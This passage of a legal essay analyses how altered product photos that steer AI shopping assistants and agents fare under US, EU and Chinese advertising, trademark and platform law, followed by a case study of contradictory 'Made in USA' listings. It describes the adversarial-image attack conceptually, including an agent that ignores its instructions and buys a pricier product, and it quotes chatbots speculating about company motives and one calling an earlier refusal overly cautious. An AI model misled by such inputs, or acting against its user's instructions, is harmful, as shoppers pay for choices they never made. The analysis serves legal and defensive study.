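Such a rule would let a marketplace remove a photo without proving that it deceived a shopper, which is the difficult part of a case under most of the relevant laws.

### Promotion: who was misled?

Four laws bear most directly on the cheap watch. The Chinese one is in its revised form, in force since 15 October 2025.

| Law | Who can act | What they must normally show |
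|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 5 (US) | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A practice likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choice, or one that causes substantial harm they can't reasonably avoid |
| Lanham Act, section 43(a) (US) | A business that loses sales or reputation | A false or misleading claim in advertising about the advertiser's goods or someone else's |
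| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (EU) | National authorities and, in many countries, competitors and consumer groups | Deception likely to change the average consumer's decision, or a breach of professional diligence that distorts it |
| Anti-Unfair Competition Law (China) | Market regulators and injured businesses | False or misleading publicity, or misleading information that damages a competitor's reputation |

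The seller's obvious defence is that any false claim came from the assistant. The photo shows the watch as it is, the title and price are true, and the buyer receives what the photo showed.

An American regulator could argue that the seller used the assistant to mislead the shopper. In *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922), the Supreme Court considered a manufacturer that labelled underwear as wool when some of it contained as little as 10% wool. Shopkeepers knew what the labels meant but the public didn't, and the Court held the manufacturer responsible even though shopkeepers sold the goods. The case of the cheap watch is different because the wool labels themselves misled shoppers, while the altered photo tells a shopper nothing false, even on close inspection.

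The FTC might therefore do better to call the practice unfair instead of deceptive. Shoppers can't reasonably avoid a change they can't see, and the change brings them no benefit. The FTC would still have to show substantial harm, although small losses to many people can count. Someone who pays $50 for a watch worth $50 has lost only the chance to choose something better. The harm is clearer when an agent ignores its instructions and buys a $499 coffee machine instead of a $30 one.

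Section 5 of the FTC Act doesn't require proof of intent, which makes a case easier to prove. But the FTC usually can't fine a first offender under section 5 alone, without a specific rule or an earlier order. Its rule on fake reviews, 16 CFR Part 465, allows fines of more than $50,000 per violation, but a seller's own listing photo isn't a review. The rule could apply if the seller secretly runs a comparison website that claims to be independent, whether or not the photos are altered.

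A competitor such as Casio could sue under the Lanham Act. When an advertisement is literally true, the plaintiff usually needs evidence that it misled buyers, often from a survey. Casio could survey two groups of shoppers, showing one the assistant's advice based on the altered photo and the other its advice based on the original. This would measure the effect of the advice, so Casio would also have to persuade the court to treat the advice as a result of the seller's advertising. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court described the usual injury as consumers withholding trade from the plaintiff because the advertising deceived them, so a court may well require Casio to connect the shoppers' deception to the seller's advertising.

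Rolex might complain that the photo falsely associates the watch with its brand. American courts have ruled on a similar practice, in which website owners put hidden keywords in a page's code to attract people searching for a competitor. In *Brookfield v. West Coast Entertainment* (1999), an appeals court treated this as likely trademark infringement. Later courts have been more reluctant to find infringement when shoppers can easily see whose product they are looking at, and a $50 listing under an unknown brand name would make that fairly clear.

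In a 2013 dispute between two makers of sorting machines, BEST and Visys, the EU's Court of Justice held that keywords can count as advertising even when they are hidden from a website's visitors and addressed to a search engine. The case concerned a different directive, on misleading and comparative advertising, and the Court didn't decide that every hidden keyword misleads. Still, a seller who argues that pixels meant for a machine aren't advertising would have to explain why this judgment doesn't apply.

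Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a practice can be misleading even if the information is factually correct, and the general ban on unfair practices doesn't require deception. An authority could argue that secretly altering a photo to influence an assistant breaches professional diligence and impairs the shopper's ability to make an informed choice. The authority would still need evidence that the photo was likely to affect what an average consumer bought.

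The revised Chinese law bans misleading publicity that deceives consumers or other businesses. The company behind a shopping assistant is another business, so a regulator might not have to identify a deceived shopper. It is unclear whether deceiving a company's model counts as deceiving the company. No court or regulator in any of these places seems to have decided a case about a perturbed product photo.

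The question is harder when an AI agent makes the purchase, because the shopper may never see the photo or any advice. American law has long accepted that software can make a binding purchase for its user, but it is much less settled on what counts as deceiving that software.

### Sabotage

A perturbed photo of someone else's product is easier to challenge in some respects. Apple can compare the photo with its own original, and a reseller has no innocent reason to move the photo's embedding towards a candy watch. The Lanham Act expressly covers misrepresentations of another company's goods. The Chinese law bans spreading misleading information that damages a competitor's reputation and, since the revision, also bans getting others to spread it.

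The altered photo still looks like an Apple Watch, though, so the saboteur can use the same defence as the seller of the cheap watch. Apple would also have to link the photo to lost sales, and may need the assistant's records to do so.

Copyright could provide a simpler route. If Apple owns the photo and the reseller had no permission to alter it, Apple can object to the altered copy without proving that it misled anyone. This doesn't help if the saboteur took the photo, as with an altered picture in a customer review. The FTC's review rule covers such a review if the reviewer doesn't exist or misrepresents their experience with the product. A competitor who bought the watch and wrote an accurate review, but attached an altered picture, might argue that the rule doesn't apply.

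### The marketplace's share of responsibility

The EU's Digital Services Act requires marketplaces to verify who their traders are, provide a way to report illegal listings, and give reasons when they remove one. They don't have to monitor everything that sellers upload. The largest platforms must also assess systemic risks, including how intentional manipulation of their services affects those risks. An altered photo that steers a marketplace's own assistant fits the description of intentional manipulation fairly well. But to get such a photo removed as illegal content, Apple or Casio would first have to show that it breaks some other law.

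The EU's AI Act mentions adversarial examples by name, but its requirement to resist them applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and an ordinary shopping assistant isn't a high-risk system.

In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. It is less clear whether this protection covers a recommendation that a platform's own model wrote after misreading a photo.

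According to Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Public Comment On Whether To Update Rule On Impersonation*, the FTC asked in September 2026 whether its rule against impersonating businesses and governments should cover platforms whose tools help scammers, including tools that generate images and product listings. It also asked how much knowledge or participation should make a platform liable, and invited comments on Section 230. In December 2024, the FTC had decided not to proceed with a provision against supplying goods or services for impersonation. That provision could also have covered a service that alters photos for dishonest sellers, at least where the photos falsely suggest a link to a brand. So far the FTC has only asked questions, and it must go through a slower process than usual before making a rule.

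### The "Made in USA" listings

A marketplace may have a working check and not use it. *Made in America, Hidden by AI* (Meyer and Harris, 2026), a study for Columbia Law School's Center for Law and the Economy, examined Amazon's Alexa for Shopping and Walmart's Sparky. It looked for products whose title or listing said "Made in USA" but which also gave their origin as another country or "imported". The assistants could detect these contradictions when asked, but the listings stayed up without a warning.

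The check compares two pieces of text on the same page and involves no altered pixels. It is a simpler version of the comparison between a photo and its listing described earlier. A contradiction is a good reason to ask the seller for an explanation, but it doesn't prove fraud, because the seller may have filled in one field wrongly.

The study shows that mislabelled listings were easy to find, but not how common they are. In *Walmart and Amazon’s AI Chatbots Can Spot ‘Made in USA’ Fraud*, written for a group that campaigns for American manufacturing, Adams (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that they found "dozens" of mislabelled products and that only their time limited the number. The assistants detected some contradictions, but that doesn't show how many false alarms they would raise across a whole catalogue.

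The researchers also noticed that small changes in wording affected Alexa's answers. When they asked for boots or fly-fishing reels "made in the USA", it answered that it had no access to that information, but when they asked for products "in the USA", it produced a list. It also readily listed products made in China. PPC Land reports that the Wall Street Journal's Leadership Institute reproduced the effect of rewording, so it was probably not a one-time fault.

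The assistants' explanations are much weaker evidence. Asked why it didn't flag suspicious claims, Sparky answered that the FTC usually pursues manufacturers, not retailers, and added, "That's a business calculation, not a legal justification" (Godoy, *Amazon, Walmart AI detect made in USA fraud*, Reuters). Alexa answered that until the harm cost Amazon something, "it remains easier to do nothing". Baratta (2026), writing in The American Prospect, took such answers as confirmation of a deliberate strategy.

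A chatbot can produce a plausible motive for a company's decision without any information about how it was made. Asking why Walmart fails to act already implies that it could act, and public criticism of large retailers contains many possible answers. Sparky also gave the Journal a different explanation, that any earlier refusal had been "overly cautious". Internal messages or the assistants' instructions would be much better evidence of company policy.

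Amazon told News 12 that it doesn't intentionally withhold countries of origin, that product pages show them when they are available, and that it acts against sellers who break its rules (Callahan, 2026, *Columbia report questions how Amazon, Walmart AI shopping tools*). In September it called the accusation "fundamentally wrong" and said that Alexa sends shoppers to the product page to ensure accuracy, according to Asianet Newsable's *Amazon, Walmart Face FTC Probe Call Over AI Chatbots*. Walmart didn't respond to the Journal or News 12.

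Amazon's explanation would account for general caution, but not for why the assistant is cautious about American products and forthcoming about Chinese ones. That difference may have an innocent reason, since "Made in USA" has a strict legal meaning, that "all or virtually all" of the product comes from the United States, and a company lawyer might want the assistant to avoid the phrase. That wouldn't explain why contradictory listings carried no warning.

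The FTC warned Amazon and Walmart about such listings in July 2025, a year before the study appeared. Its letter to Amazon said that sellers had claimed American origin for products that their own listings described as imported, and that such claims were likely to be illegal unless the sellers could substantiate them. Walmart received a similar letter. Neither letter assessed whether the marketplace itself had broken the law, according to PPC Land. In March 2026, an executive order directed the FTC to prioritize false claims of American origin.

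Senators Tammy Baldwin and Rick Scott asked the FTC in September 2026 to investigate Amazon and Walmart (Singh, 2026, *Amazon, Walmart chatbots attract senator ire over ‘made in USA’ label snags*). Six days later, they were still waiting for a substantive reply (Rothauser, 2026, *Sens. Await FTC Reply On Amazon, Walmart Shopping Bots*).

The FTC's fourth "Made in USA" case of the year, in November, was against Elk River, an Alabama maker of safety harnesses. Legal 500's *$4.4M False “Made In USA” Claims Enforcement Action* (2026) describes a proposed settlement with a $4.4 million judgment, of which the company would pay only $72,527, or less than 2%, because it can't afford the rest. A marketplace could pay much more, but it faces less risk if regulators mostly pursue its suppliers.

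Baratta reports that Meyer and Harris want Congress to let members of the public sue over fraud that platforms drive. A marketplace's costs would then depend less on the FTC's priorities. But a shopper would still have to discover that a photo had been altered before suing over it, which is harder than noticing that a page says both "Made in USA" and "imported."

A marketplace's incentive to deal with altered photos also depends on whether they steer shoppers toward cheaper or more expensive products. Suppose the marketplace takes 15% of each sale. If an altered photo makes an assistant recommend the $50 watch instead of the $440 G-Shock, and the shopper buys it, the marketplace earns $7.50 instead of $66. If an agent buys the $499 coffee machine instead of the $30 one, the marketplace earns about $75 instead of $4.50, unless the customer returns the machine. The marketplace initially earns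 more from the attack that makes shoppers spend more, though returns and lost trust may still make both attacks worth stopping.
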